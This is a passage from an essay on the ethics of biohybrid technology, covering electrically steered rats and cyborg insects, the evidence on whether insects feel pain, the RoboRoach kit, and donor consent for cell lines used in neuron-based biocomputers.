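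Evidence about whether a signal feels good or bad would probably have to start with people, who can say how it feels. Patients on morphine sometimes report that a pain is still there but no longer bothers them. By comparing such states, researchers might distinguish the activity that makes a sensation unpleasant from the activity involved in detecting it or learning from it. They could then look for the same mechanism in an assembloid and test whether the training signal activates it. A positive result would be a serious warning, but a negative one would be less informative because the tissue might produce bad feelings in some other way. This search would hardly be possible in the flat cultures that play Pong and Doom, because they lack the brain regions where researchers would look for the mechanism.

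## Living animals used as parts of machines

One way to steer a rat is to stimulate its reward circuit directly. Rats have circuits for both pain and pleasure, and few people doubt that they can feel, so the main question is how the steering affects the rat's life. A flat neural culture has no known circuits for either, so it is hard to say what a training signal could feel like to it. Insects are an intermediate case because they have complete nervous systems, but scientists still disagree about whether they feel pain.

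### Steering a rat by reward

Talwar, Xu and Hawley (2002), in *Rat navigation guided by remote control*, trained rats using only pulses to the brain. The team's patent, *Method and apparatus for guiding movement of a freely roaming animal* (Chapin, Talwar and colleagues, 2011), describes the method in detail. The researchers implanted one pair of electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres in the brain's reward system, and two more pairs in the areas of cortex that receive signals from the left and right whiskers. Each rat wore a 28-gram backpack that took commands from a laptop up to 500 metres away. A typical command delivered ten pulses in a tenth of a second through one of the electrode pairs.

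Training began in a figure-of-eight maze. The operator stimulated one whisker area, which presumably felt to the rat like a light touch on that side of the face, and then rewarded a correct turn with a pulse to the reward bundle. Accounts differ about which turn was correct. The patent describes rats turning away from the touch, as they would habitually turn from a wall, while Science News' *Rescue Rat* reported that the team rewarded them for turning towards it, which would require the rats to learn a new habit.

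After ten sessions the rats turned on cue in open ground as well. A reward pulse also worked as a command to go forward, because it made the rat want to keep moving. If a rat hesitated at a high step, the operator sent more pulses, and harder obstacles required more. One rat climbed a ladder, crossed a narrow ledge, went down some steps, passed through a hoop and descended a 70-degree ramp. The rats averaged 0.3 metres a second and worked for up to an hour, the limit of the test.

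The operators could also send rats across brightly lit open spaces, which rats normally avoid. But according to innovations-report's *Remote-Controlled Rats*, even continuous reward stimulation could not make a rat jump from a dangerous height. Talwar said the rats lived as long as normal and behaved like any other rats when not wearing the backpacks. "They're not zombies," he said, though he agreed the work needed ethical debate.

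Other groups have since changed the method. *A Novel Method for the Locomotion Control of a Rat Robot*, from 2025, notes that trained responses fade some time after the experiments end. It describes instead stimulating other midbrain pathways that make the rat turn without learning a cue. In *Rattractor*, Sudo, Fujiwara and colleagues (2023) used reward stimulation to keep rats inside a "virtual cage", an area with no walls. A camera tracked each rat, and the rat's position controlled the stimulation.

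### Steering beetles and cockroaches

Insects need no training, because engineers can imitate signals that insects already respond to. When something touches an insect's left antenna, the insect tends to turn right, and an electrical pulse in the antenna has much the same effect. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Burst Stimulation for Sustained Locomotion Control and Autonomous Navigation*, used this reflex to steer darkling beetles, which weigh less than a gram. They put a wire in each antenna to turn the beetle and one in the front edge of each wing case to drive it forward. A fifth wire, behind the head, completed the circuit.

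Cameras tracked the beetle while software compared its heading with the direction of the next point on a curved path. If the beetle was more than 25 degrees off course, the software stimulated an antenna, using a higher pulse rate for a larger error. Otherwise it stimulated the wing cases. This reverses the arrangement in DishBrain, where living neurons controlled a program.

With a check every second, the beetles completed 73% of runs along a path about 1.1 metres long and strayed from it by about 12 millimetres on average. A good run took about a minute and 42 stimuli. The test used five beetles in a bare arena, each on a thin wire that carried the signals, so it gives little evidence of how they would do in rubble. The success rate may be too low, because it counts as failures some runs that the team cut short by mistake.

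Lin, Vuong and colleagues (2025), in *Cyborg insect factory*, steered Madagascar hissing cockroaches with electrodes inserted into a soft membrane near the front legs. They avoided the antennae because electrodes there are hard to fit and destroy the insect's ability to find its way around obstacles. A pulse on one side made the foreleg on that side contract, and the cockroach turned by 70 to 80 degrees. Pulses on both sides slowed it from 6.3 to 2.0 centimetres a second.

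*Electrical Stimulation of Coleopteran Muscle for Initiating Flight* (Choo, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports that stimulating the flight muscles of large beetles made them take off in more than 90% of attempts, and that the beetles could still fly freely afterwards. *The world's 9 weirdest real-life cyborg insects* (Burns, 2026) describes hawkmoths that received electrodes as pupae and emerged as adults with the electrodes embedded in their flight muscles.

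### Tests and announcements in 2025 and 2026

After the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025, Singapore's rescue team used ten cyborg cockroaches to search collapsed buildings. The insects found no survivors. The deployment shows that a team could use them on site, but not that they did the job better than a camera on a pole.

Most other claims of deployment come from companies. SWARM Biotactics, a German start-up founded in 2024, is developing cockroaches that carry cameras, microphones and radar. Jacobs reports in *A German startup is turning cockroaches into cyborg spies* that the company is testing them with the German armed forces, and that its chief executive, Stefan Wilhelm, expected the first larger deployments within 18 to 24 months. 24tv.ua's later *НАТО вооружается тараканами киборгами* says the insects have entered operational use within NATO, but that claim originated in a LinkedIn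 post by Wilhelm. Genbeta's *Crean cucarachas cyborg guiadas por IA* notes that field tests do not show how long the company can control an insect on a real mission. The three hours of control it cites come from a separate laboratory study.

*Progresses of animal robots* (Zhou, Mei and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers have steered pigeons outdoors by stimulating brain regions involved in movement, touch and emotion. In late 2025 the Russian company Neiry announced flight tests of pigeons with brain implants, but an announcement is much weaker evidence than a published trial. A Chinese team reported in 2025 that its controller could turn honeybees in about nine out of ten attempts in the laboratory. Powering the controller is still a serious obstacle because a bee can lift so little.

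Published work on rescue is also mostly at the laboratory stage. In *Paraborg*, Le, Phan and colleagues (2026) put a spring-loaded syringe on giant burrowing cockroaches and manually steered them past three checkpoints to a silicone target. All 25 runs reached the target area, and 18 ended with a successful injection. The team says the system needs substantial advances before anyone could use it in a real emergency, partly because the needle hits harder than is usual for human skin. Mogensen (2026) reports in *Scientists just unveiled "cyborg" cockroaches that can breathe underwater for hours* that a group in Singapore has given cockroaches a diving suit that lets them stay underwater for up to three hours. gHale (2026) reports in *Cyborg Cockroaches Learn to Navigate* that Japanese and Indonesian researchers are developing navigation software that lets cockroaches climb over obstacles instead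 of going around them.

Cyborg insects may be closer to production than to useful deployment. Lin and colleagues' robot arm fitted a cockroach with its electrodes and backpack in 68 seconds, a job that takes a person about 15 minutes. With loading and unloading, four insects took just under eight minutes. At that rate, one machine could equip about 250 in an eight-hour day.

### Whether insects feel pain

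Pain is an unpleasant experience, while nociception is detecting and avoiding harmful stimuli, which can happen without any experience. Crump, Gibbons and colleagues (2023), in *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?*, explain that a withdrawal reflex does not distinguish pain from nociception. Researchers therefore look for several kinds of evidence that would be surprising if the animal had only reflexes.

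Matilda Gibbons and her colleagues reviewed the insect evidence in 2022 using eight criteria. Four concern the nervous system:

- the animal has nociceptors, the nerve cells that detect damage
- it has brain regions that combine information from different senses
- nerve pathways connect the two
- painkillers or anaesthetics change its response to harm

The other four concern behaviour:

- it trades off avoiding harm against other needs
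- it protects or tends an injured part of its body
- it learns to avoid harm in ways that go beyond simple reflexes
- it seeks out painkillers when injured

Adult cockroaches and flies met six of the eight criteria, which the review counted as strong evidence for pain. Beetles, which engineers also often use to make cyborgs, met fewer. But the review found no good evidence that any insect failed a criterion, so a low score may mostly reflect a lack of experiments.

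Bees scored four at the time. *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*, from 2024, added a fifth by showing that bumblebees protect themselves after harmful stimulation and need their brains to do it. The paper says this moves bees into the "strong evidence" group, but also that no behaviour can prove an animal has an unpleasant feeling.

*Cockroaches as an Emerging Invertebrate Model in Bioscience Research*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment on Madagascar hissing cockroaches, the kind engineers use most. Heat made the cockroaches struggle, lift their legs and sometimes hiss. Gabapentin, a drug that relieves some kinds of pain in vertebrates, altered these responses, which is consistent with the heat causing pain but does not prove it. The review concludes that the question is unresolved but that researchers should take precautions.

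The most obvious gap in the evidence is for the last criterion. *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods*, a 2023 review, found no evidence that insects or crustaceans prefer painkillers or local anaesthetics. If an injured cockroach chose food containing a painkiller and an uninjured one did not, the injured cockroach's behaviour would be much harder to explain as a reflex.

The criteria combine several pieces of evidence, so the conclusion depends on how much weight each piece is given. As with the hermit crabs' trade-offs, the same behaviour is stronger evidence of pain in an evolved animal than in a machine. It seems reasonable to treat pain in cockroaches as a serious possibility and to be less confident about beetles until someone studies them properly.

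### Surgery, anaesthesia and fading responses

Researchers usually anaesthetise insects before surgery. Le and colleagues anaesthetised their beetles with carbon dioxide before implanting electrodes and again before removing them, "regardless of the ongoing debate about their capacity to feel pain". Lin and colleagues gave cockroaches carbon dioxide for ten minutes. *Toward generic control for soft robotic systems* (2025) describes an exposure of about one minute before the team pushed electrodes two millimetres into the parts of a cockroach's brain that process vision.

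Carbon dioxide reliably stops insects moving, but an animal that cannot move may still be able to feel. The effect also wears off quickly, while the wound and the wires remain. More importantly, anaesthesia can cover only the operation, because the animal has to be awake to be steered. A painless operation therefore would not guarantee that the animal feels no pain afterwards. Jacobs reports Wilhelm's claim that SWARM's process is painless, but nobody can know that from the current evidence.

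Rats need longer to recover. *Human Mind Control of Rat Cyborg's Continuous Locomotion with Wireless Brain-to-Brain Interface*, from 2019, describes giving rats a week's rest after brain surgery and choosing stimulation pulses to avoid seizures, since too much stimulation can harm a healthy brain.

There are far fewer figures on how long these animals survive than on how well they can be controlled. Talwar's remark about normal lifespans is reassuring, but it is not a published comparison with rats that had no surgery. Le and colleagues removed the electrodes after their experiments and treated the beetles like any others. This species lives for about three months, and the beetles used were one to two months old, so even a large effect on lifespan would be easy to miss.

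Repeated stimulation changes behaviour. When Le and colleagues stimulated beetles with ordinary continuous pulses, each turn was about 0.5 to 0.8 degrees smaller than the one before. Breaking the same pulses into short bursts produced larger turns and, at the highest pulse rates, slowed the decline by 30%.

A response may fade because the beetle has habituated (learned to ignore a signal that never leads to anything), because its muscles are tired, or because the pulses have damaged the tissue around the wire. When Lin and colleagues raised the voltage from 3.5 to 4 volts, they recorded 23.5% fewer nerve spikes and suspected injury, so they settled on 3 volts. *Locomotion Control of Cyborg Insects by Charge-Balanced Biphasic Electrical Stimulation* attributes cumulative damage to pulses that always push current the same way. When its team alternated the direction and smoothed the signal,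 which was in the animals' interest, the success rate for making cockroaches turn also rose from 76% to 96%.

Controlling an animal can conflict with its welfare. If a cockroach in the Paraborg experiments stopped responding to stimulation of both its antennae and its rear sense organs, Le and colleagues raised the pulse rate to regain control. Habituation is a fault to an engineer, but if the animal feels anything, it may be how an unpleasant signal stops bothering the animal, and a stronger signal takes that relief away. Researchers could at least set a maximum pulse rate in advance and end the session when the animal no longer responds within that limit.

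### Overriding an animal's motives

Steering an animal is not new, since a rider also makes a horse go where it would not have gone. Electrodes change how much control the animal keeps over its own movements, depending on where in the body they deliver pulses.

| Method | Example | What the animal may experience |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Pulses to a rat's medial forebrain bundle | A strong urge to continue, perhaps pleasure |
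| False touch | Pulses to a rat's whisker area or a beetle's antenna | Contact with something that is not there |
| Alarm | Pulses to a cockroach's rear sense organs or to fear regions in a vertebrate | Possibly fear, or a sense of being chased |
| Direct movement | Pulses that contract a cockroach's foreleg | Possibly its own body moving against its will |

The work on dopamine and sugar showed that wanting and liking can occur separately, so a rat that runs for the next pulse of brain stimulation has shown only that it wants the pulse. Its behavior therefore doesn't establish that the rats felt "transcendental happiness", as Talwar told Science News, or that steering by reward is as kind as it looks beside the other methods. Chapin and colleagues also describe this reward as "relatively non-satiating", whereas a rat working for food stops when it is full. In a 1965 experiment by Routtenberg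 and Lindy, some rats that had limited time to press for either food or brain stimulation chose the stimulation and starved.

Reward stimulation removes one of the usual signs that an animal is all right. People normally take a dog's eagerness for a walk as evidence that it enjoys walks, but a stimulated rat's eagerness to enter a bright arena is poor evidence that the arena has stopped frightening it, because the pulses could outweigh the fear without removing it. The operator therefore has to watch for hunger, heat and exhaustion on the rat's behalf. Watching the rat when the stimulator is off would reveal more. If it runs up to be fitted with the backpack, or stays in the room where it has worked, that would be some evidence that it likes the arrangement, though an animal with a craving might do the same.

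A simpler worry is that steering by aversion may frighten the animal. Zhou and colleagues list the amygdala and the periaqueductal grey, two regions involved in fear, among the sites that researchers have used to control rats. Some patients have reported intense fear when surgeons stimulated the periaqueductal grey. If stimulation has a similar effect in rats, steering them this way causes suffering and needs a much better justification than a reward pulse does. Insect engineers seldom describe their methods as aversive, but Le and colleagues explain that pulses to the wing cases or the rear sense organs work by triggering an escape response. If cockroaches can feel fear, they may therefore feel it each time an operator uses these pulses to drive them forward.

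Even if using an animal as part of a machine causes it no pain, someone might object that the animal has aims of its own and that a person who takes over its legs wrongs it by thwarting them. The objection has some force for rats, which explore, avoid danger and seek company. Yet people thwart such aims whenever they keep a pet indoors, and few consider that a serious wrong if the pet lives well. The objection's force seems to depend on how long the control lasts and what the animal loses. A rat that is steered for an hour and then has an ordinary day with other rats loses little, while permanent control would leave it almost no life of its own.

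Sending an animal into danger raises a separate ethical concern. Robin Murphy, who builds rescue robots, told Science News that disaster sites can have scorching temperatures or no oxygen, and that robots are valuable partly because they reduce the risk to living things. Rescue dogs face similar dangers, but a dog can refuse, and its handler usually wants it to return safely. One of the main attractions of using cockroaches is their low cost, which also makes them easier to leave behind.

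### The RoboRoach kit

In 2013 the American company Backyard Brains began selling RoboRoach, a kit that lets students steer a cockroach from a phone. The student chills the insect in iced water until it stops moving, then sands a patch of its shell and glues on a connector. One wire goes into the thorax and others into the trimmed antennae. When the student swipes the screen, electrical pulses make the cockroach turn, but after some minutes it starts to ignore them.

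Animal-welfare campaigners objected that the kit taught children to mutilate animals for fun. The philosopher Michael Allen Fox argued that the kit would encourage students to think of complex living things as machines or tools.

The company's founders, Greg Gage and Tim Marzullo, replied that the kit was not a toy. It shows students how nerves carry signals, and it can introduce treatments such as deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. They said that the iced water acts as an anaesthetic, and that the cockroaches recover and go on to eat and breed.

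The animals' recovery shows that the operation is not devastating, but animals in pain also eat and breed. Chilling probably reduces sensation, since cold slows nerves, but like carbon dioxide, it helps only during the operation. The educational argument is stronger, because an experiment that draws people into neuroscience could eventually help patients. How much this justifies depends on the alternatives. Backyard Brains also sells equipment that records signals from a student's own muscles, which teaches some of the same lessons without surgery on an animal.

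Fox's criticism is a prediction about students, and it could be right or wrong. A student who sees the cockroach stop obeying may learn that the insect is not much like a machine. Teachers could test the prediction by asking students about insects before and after the lesson.

Classroom RoboRoaches and laboratory cyborg insects undergo similar procedures, and the laboratory may use stronger pulses for longer. If the classroom version is wrong because cockroaches may feel pain, the laboratory version needs a purpose good enough to outweigh that pain. Finding earthquake survivors would probably be a good enough reason if the insects really helped, but a demonstration for investors would not.

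### Why a dish gets more attention than a rat

Cultured human neurons attract a great deal of the ethical debate about living machines, although the flat cultures in present biocomputers almost certainly do not feel pain and rats almost certainly do. If concern should depend on likely suffering, rats seem to deserve more attention than these cultures. For someone who puts the chance that a rat can suffer at 99% and the chance for a flat culture at 0.1%, the culture's suffering would have to be about a thousand times worse than the rat's to deserve equal concern.

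Some of the attention comes from concerns about cell donors and unease about using human neurons, but both are unrelated to how much the tissue could suffer.

A better defence is that the amount of debate about a subject need not reflect the level of moral concern for it. Ethicists may write more about organoids because the questions are new, while the ethics of experiments on rats already has a long literature and an established system of review. Engineers are also trying to make neural tissue more complex, and it is sensible to discuss the risks before they arise. These reasons can justify many papers about organoids, but they cannot justify treating tissue in a dish with more care than a rat.

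The defence fails for insects. Le and colleagues note that ethical rules for research on invertebrates and biohybrids are still being developed. The evidence that a cockroach can feel pain is far better than the evidence for any flat culture of neurons, and engineers already have a machine that can turn hundreds of cockroaches a day into vehicles. Ethicists who want to focus on cases where sentience is uncertain and the numbers could soon be large should probably give insects more attention.

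## Whether cell donors have agreed

Suppose a woman whose mother had dementia gives blood for research into the disease. Ten years later she learns that neurons grown from her cells are playing a shooting game in a company's demonstration. Her complaint, if she has one, is that others used her cells for a purpose she never accepted, since nobody took more blood than she offered and her health is no worse. Whether that complaint is fair depends largely on what she agreed to.

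### From the donor to the user

A donor gives her agreement on a form at a hospital. The hospital passes her blood to a biobank, which stores human material for research and replaces her name with a code. A laboratory turns some of the blood cells into a line of stem cells, a supplier sells frozen vials of the line, and a company grows neurons from one vial. The user may be a student abroad who stimulates the neurons over the internet. All these people ought to know what the donor allowed, but those near the end of the chain may see only a summary of her form, in which "research into dementia" can easily become "research use".

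FinalSpark grows its organoids from stem cells it buys from a clinic in Japan, according to a reporter quoted by Slashdot who visited the company. The stem cells are made from the skin cells of anonymous donors. According to *Biocomputing*, a 2026 feature, FinalSpark has given nine universities free remote access to its equipment. "I give you access to my brain organoids," its co-founder Fred Jordan said. A skin donor in Japan may therefore be supplying neurons for a program written at a university in another country, and the programmer has no way to ask what the donor expected.

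DishBrain's human cells came from newborn boys, who could not consent, so any permission must have come from someone else, presumably a parent. The boys may never learn that their cells became a stem cell line, or that cells from that line were used to play Pong.

According to Exame (2026), a group of researchers writing in *Nature* said that consent forms for biomedical research rarely mention computing, engineering or commercial technology. Biobanks told the Nuffield Council on Bioethics that they tend to ask for general permission and seldom name particular projects. The Asilomar Conference report also describes consent for stem cell research as fairly broad. It adds that embryonic stem cell lines often come from embryos left over from fertility treatment, in which case the prospective parents gave permission.

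This evidence is about consent forms in general. The forms for the cell lines used in DishBrain and by FinalSpark could allow more or fewer uses than usual. The suppliers could resolve this by publishing the wording with the names removed.

### What different kinds of consent protect

Lewis and Holm (2022), in *Organoid biobanking, autonomy and the limits of consent*, describe four functions of consent. Consent makes touching someone's body lawful. It involves telling people about risks, which also protects the institution from being sued. It lets donors limit what others may do with their material, and it permits the use of their personal data. By the time a cell line reaches a biocomputer, the tissue has already been collected and the donor faces hardly any physical risk. The remaining issues are mostly the donor's control over how the cells are used and, to a lesser extent, privacy.

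Biobanks can give donors more or less of this control:

| Arrangement | What the donor accepts | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific consent | A named project or kind of use | Control over each use | Slow and costly for a bank that serves many projects |
| Broad consent | Future research that nobody has yet specified | One decision covers many useful studies | The donor cannot know what the studies will be |
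| Tiered consent | Some categories of use but not others | Respects objections the donor already has | The categories may leave out a later invention |
| Dynamic consent | Choices the donor can change as new uses appear | Control over many years | The bank must stay in touch |
| Renewed consent | A new use of a sample already given | Can cover a use that nobody foresaw | Somebody has to find the donor |
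| Consent for governance | A set of rules and a body that will apply them | New uses get a proper review | The body may allow something the donor dislikes |

Broad consent is the usual choice because a biobank may hold samples from thousands of people for decades. Lewis and Holm object that it cannot be fully informed, since the risks depend on studies that nobody has designed yet. They also describe a reply from Barbara Prainsack and Alena Buyx, who argue that the risks of biobank research are often small and that people may knowingly accept some uncertainty to help others. The reply is convincing about risk but less so about purpose, because accepting uncertainty to help patients does not mean accepting it to help a games company.

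Under consent for governance, donors approve a process for making decisions about uses of their cells that can't be foreseen when they donate. Donors might learn, for example, that a committee will review every unusual request and that some of its members will be donors. Lewis and Holm point out that such a committee protects the interests of donors as a group. If nine out of ten donors are happy for their neurons to be used to play games, the committee may well allow that use for the tenth donor's cells too.

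Lewis and Holm argue more broadly that consent is a yes-or-no decision, whereas respecting someone's autonomy means letting them choose according to their own values. The same person can have good reasons to give cells for a drug test and to refuse them for a computer, and a signed broad consent form doesn't record those reasons.

Another approach is to anonymise the sample, which cuts its link to the donor. *Advances and applications of brain organoids in central nervous system disorders* gives the conventional rule for reusing human tissue as "consent or anonymization", so a researcher who has removed the names may not need to ask again. This protects donors from an employer or insurer who might learn about their health. It does not help a donor who objects to the use itself, and it leaves her worse off in one respect, because nobody can then tell her about the use or ask her permission.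 It also prevents researchers from returning medically useful findings. The anonymity is incomplete because every cell in the line still carries the donor's genome, which someone could in principle match to a relative in a genealogy database.

### The comment in *Nature*

On 27 July 2026 *Nature* published a comment arguing that consent is a more pressing ethical problem for biocomputing than consciousness. According to Exame's summary, people usually donate cells for health research. Someone who gives tissue for cancer research may have no idea that it could become part of a computer, perhaps a commercial one. Broad consent to future biomedical research may therefore not cover engineering.

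This argument can rest on the wording of the consent form or on what the donor expected. If a form permits "health research", using the cells to play Doom falls outside it. Even if the form permits "any future research", which covers Doom on a literal reading, a donor who signed it in a cancer ward would still have had medicine in mind. The argument from wording is stronger where it applies, because it shows that whoever uses the cells has no permission at all. The argument from expectations applies to more forms but is harder to use, since almost every donor would be surprised by something that happens in a laboratory.

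Health research and computing can also be hard to tell apart. Suppose a drug company has a culture play Pong to see whether an epilepsy drug worsens its performance. This is health research, but it uses the same cells, chip and software as a demonstration for investors. A consent form limited to health research would therefore permit some uses of a biocomputer and forbid others. The supplier would have to find out what each customer was doing, which is difficult when customers work remotely.

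Qazinform's *Lab-grown brain computers spark new ethical debate* reports that the researchers would prefer scientists to make new stem cell lines from donors who explicitly agree to biocomputing. If scientists cannot do this, they should ask earlier donors for renewed consent. If neither option is feasible, an independent ethics committee should decide whether to allow an existing line. The researchers also want dedicated biocomputing committees to review each project's ethics and the source of its cells.

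The order makes sense because each step down relies less on the donor's own decision. A committee can judge that a use is reasonable, or that most donors would probably accept it, but it cannot agree on a donor's behalf. How often companies rely on a committee will depend on how people interpret "feasible". Nearly every company will do so if the word means "cheap and convenient", but very few new products will need a committee if it means "possible", because somebody can almost always take a blood sample from a willing volunteer.

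### The Havasupai samples and Henrietta Lacks's cells

The *Nature* comment cites the Havasupai, a small Native American tribe that lives in the Grand Canyon. In the early 1990s, members gave blood to Arizona State University researchers in the hope of learning why the tribe had a high rate of diabetes. According to Exame, researchers later used the samples to study ancestry and mental illness. The ancestry research was especially painful because it concerned ancient migration from Asia, while the tribe's tradition places its origin in the canyon. A member of the tribe discovered these uses at a student's presentation in 2003, and the tribe sued. In 2010 the university settled, paying $700,000 to 41 members and returning the remaining blood.

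The consent form permitted research on the causes of "behavioral/medical disorders", a broad phrase that arguably covers schizophrenia but hardly covers migration. The donors understood their consent much more narrowly, because the conversations had been about diabetes. This part of the case is the most relevant to biocomputing. People gave samples for a medical purpose they cared about, a general phrase allowed more than they realised, and their objection did not depend on physical injury. The settlement also suggests that a broad form may not protect an institution from a long and expensive dispute, but it set no legal precedent because no court decided whether the consent was valid.

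The analogy with the Havasupai case is weaker on harm. Studies of schizophrenia and inbreeding produced claims that could embarrass the Havasupai as a group, but no one can learn anything about a donor or the donor's relatives from a Pong score. The Havasupai were also a small community that the researchers knew and could easily have asked again, whereas an anonymous skin donor is much harder to find. It is also harder for a university to return a stem cell line than a tube of blood, because the line may already be in dozens of freezers.

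In 1951 doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital treated Henrietta Lacks, a 31-year-old Black woman, for cervical cancer. They took a piece of her tumour and used it for research without asking her, which was common at the time. Her cells became the first human cell line to multiply indefinitely in a laboratory. She died that year. Laboratories around the world used the line, known as HeLa, for work that included developing the polio vaccine, and companies sold it. Her family did not learn about the line until the 1970s. In 2013 scientists published its genome without asking the family, and the US National Institutes of Health then agreed to give family members a part in deciding who could see the data. Her estate sued the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific in 2021 for profiting from the cells, and the two sides settled in 2023 on confidential terms.

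Like the stem cell lines in biocomputers, HeLa outlived its donor, multiplied without limit and became a product. HeLa also shows how a cell line can affect the donor's family, since relatives share much of the genome. However, Lacks didn't agree to any research, while most donors of modern stem cell lines presumably signed a form. Her case therefore supports asking people before using their cells, but it doesn't help much in deciding which uses a signed form covers. The newborn boys whose cells were used to make DishBrain are closer to her position, because they didn't agree either, though a parent may have agreed for them.

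The injustice in Lacks's case also had causes that are absent from most stem cell donations. She was a poor patient in a segregated hospital, and her family struggled to afford medical care while others sold her cells. A comparison between a biocomputer and HeLa should specify which of these circumstances the two cases share.

### Arguments for keeping broad consent

Many researchers think asking donors for specific consent to each project would be unworkable. A biobank that supplies a hundred projects would have to contact each donor a hundred times, and each unanswered letter would hold up a study. Donors might find this tiresome too, and the Nuffield Council notes that some would prefer never to hear from the bank again. KIOS's *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates unease* (2026) reports that scientists and patient advocates at Asilomar tended to stress the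 need for quick answers and cures, while bioethicists were more likely to talk about consent.

This argument is strong for medicine and much weaker for computing. Researchers studying a rare form of epilepsy need cells from people who have it, and there may be only a few hundred of them, whereas nearly any healthy adult can supply cells for a biocomputer. Cell lines started from a small blood sample can last for years, so a few dozen volunteers who had explicitly agreed to biocomputing could probably supply the whole industry. Stem cell lines vary in how well they turn into neurons, and laboratories have years of data on the lines they already use, which is a reason to allow them a few years to switch.

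A second argument is that many past donors cannot be traced. Some have died, and some biobanks destroyed the records that linked names to samples. In *The Donation of Human Biological Material for Brain Organoid Research*, Kataoka, Gyngell and colleagues (2024) accept that it would be unrealistic to recontact the donors of stem cell lines already on the market, and conclude that ethical oversight is even more important for those lines. This is a good reason not to require renewed consent in every case, but it does not show that a donor's silence amounts to permission, particularly when an engineer could use a different cell line.

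Defenders of broad consent also say that nobody can fully foresee how donated cells will be used. In 2010, nobody writing a consent form would have thought of a rented computer made of neurons, and today's forms will also omit uses that nobody expects. The people who wrote the old forms were therefore not careless to leave biocomputing out. But it is now a known use, and new forms could easily mention it. A clause such as "your cells may become part of a computer, including one that a company sells" would give most people enough information to decide whether they minded.

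Participants at the Asilomar Conference discussed these arguments but did not agree on the best kind of consent. They thought some people who are comfortable with stem cell research in general might object to brain organoids, and that others would accept an organoid in a dish but not in an animal's brain. They singled out biocomputing as an especially novel use. Some donors might have religious or moral objections to combining humans and machines, and others might want to protect the dignity of human neural tissue. Participants also wondered what to tell a donor who feared that an organoid might keep some of her memories. It is implausible that it would, because the reprogrammed skin or blood cells were never part of her brain, but a sentence on the consent form could reassure her.

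A separate working group on communication with donors disagreed about whether brain organoids need special rules. *Transparency and ongoing communication with participants in brain organoid research* reports that some members thought the perception that organoids might one day be sentient was enough to justify such rules, and that many donors in this field have brain disorders and may need extra protection. Others replied that any stem cell line can have unforeseen uses, and that special rules might persuade the public that organoids have feelings. The second objection is weaker for a rule about computing, which need not imply anything about sentience.

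In 2011 the Nuffield Council accepted general consent to future research, provided that donors learn the range of possible uses and can set limits. In its report on neural organoids, the Council keeps to this approach but admits that the range has become difficult to list, as biocomputing shows. It recommends that institutions review their consent processes to see whether donors should get more information. It also wants an alliance of tissue banks, regulators, funders and journal editors to write guidance on consent that covers long storage and later uses, and wants funders to find out how much donors would like to know. It says British tissue banks should refuse requests from abroad if the intended use would be illegal or ethically unacceptable in Britain.

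The rule about foreign requests could help considerably with biocomputing, because it requires the bank to ask what the cells will be used for before sending them. It would not help with cell lines that have already been sent, or with a customer who changes plans later.

### If the tissue might be conscious

A better-worded consent form would not remove two uncertainties that Kataoka and colleagues describe: whether future organoids would be conscious, and how much their kind of consciousness would matter.

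Kataoka and colleagues think this undermines broad consent, because some donors would object to their cells being used to create a conscious being. They cite Hank Greely, who argues that such a controversial use needs explicit consent. But uncertainty is a problem for specific consent too. A researcher who asks a donor to approve a particular experiment may have to say that it could produce something that suffers, that nobody knows how likely this is, and that philosophers disagree about what would follow. Kataoka and colleagues accept that people can knowingly agree to uncertain things, but think that too much uncertainty makes the agreement invalid.

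It is hard to say where that point would be. Volunteers in the first human trial of a drug also agree to risks that nobody can quantify, and most people regard their consent as valid if the doctors are honest about the uncertainty. Kataoka and colleagues consider the uncertainty about present organoids low enough for valid consent, so this part of their argument hardly matters yet for flat cultures playing Pong.

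Kataoka and colleagues' other, more important argument is that a donor can accept risks to herself, but not on behalf of an organoid, if it could suffer. They compare this to research in which scientists put human cells into animals. The cell donor's permission does not make it acceptable to hurt the animal, and a committee still has to decide whether the experiment justifies the harm. Likewise, a donor who says "do whatever you like with my neurons" has settled only her own claims. They warn against using consent as an "ethics-wash" for controversial research.

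They add that a donor who contributes to unethical research becomes complicit in it, even if she doesn't care about organoids. So they propose that researchers get consent for each project, explain both uncertainties, assure donors that measures are in place to protect the organoids, and carry out those measures. They reject consent for governance for now. In their view, so few people understand brain organoids that a donor could approve sensible rules and still be horrified to learn that her cells had become something that might be conscious.

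The claim about complicity seems too strong for a donor who gave blood in good faith and never heard of the experiment. It better fits a donor who knows the details and consents anyway. The claim about harm to others holds in both cases, so even perfect consent from every donor would not settle the welfare question.

### Withdrawal, payment and profit

Some donors want to be able to change their minds, according to Qazinform. A biobank can simply destroy a tube of blood, but a stem cell line is much harder to withdraw. The bank can stop sending out vials, but customers have their own frozen stocks, published results remain public, and an anonymous donor cannot show which line is hers. A consent form that promises withdrawal should therefore specify what that means in practice. A biocomputer company might realistically promise to start no new cultures from the line. Cultures in such machines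 last for months at most, so the donor's neurons would be out of use fairly soon.

If an organoid became sentient and so mattered for its own sake, destroying it because the donor had withdrawn consent would harm it. Kataoka and colleagues cite a proposal that, in the extreme case of an organoid able to make its own decisions, research might continue after the donor withdrew, as long as it did not destroy the organoid. No such organoid is in prospect, but the proposal follows from the idea that the donor's claims are separate from the organoid's.

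Paying donors raises fewer problems than it seems to. People have traditionally given tissue to research as a gift, and *Transforming Brain Organoids Into Functional Platforms*, a 2026 review, says that increasingly complex organoids raise questions about whether donors should share the benefits. One worry is that a large sum could tempt poor people to agree to something they find repugnant. A modest fee for an hour's time and a blood sample is unlikely to do that. Payment might even make the arrangement more honest, because a donor paid by a company knows she is dealing with a business, whereas an unpaid donor in a hospital may think she is helping patients.

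It is harder to justify giving an individual donor a share of the profits. Lacks's cells were valuable because they grew when other people's died. John Moore, an American leukaemia patient, had cells that produced useful proteins, and his doctor patented a cell line made from them without telling him. In 1990 the Supreme Court of California ruled that Moore did not own the cells once they had left his body, but that the doctor should have disclosed his financial interest. By contrast, a company building a biocomputer could use another healthy donor if one refused, and most of the machine's value would come from the chip, the software and the work of keeping the cells alive.

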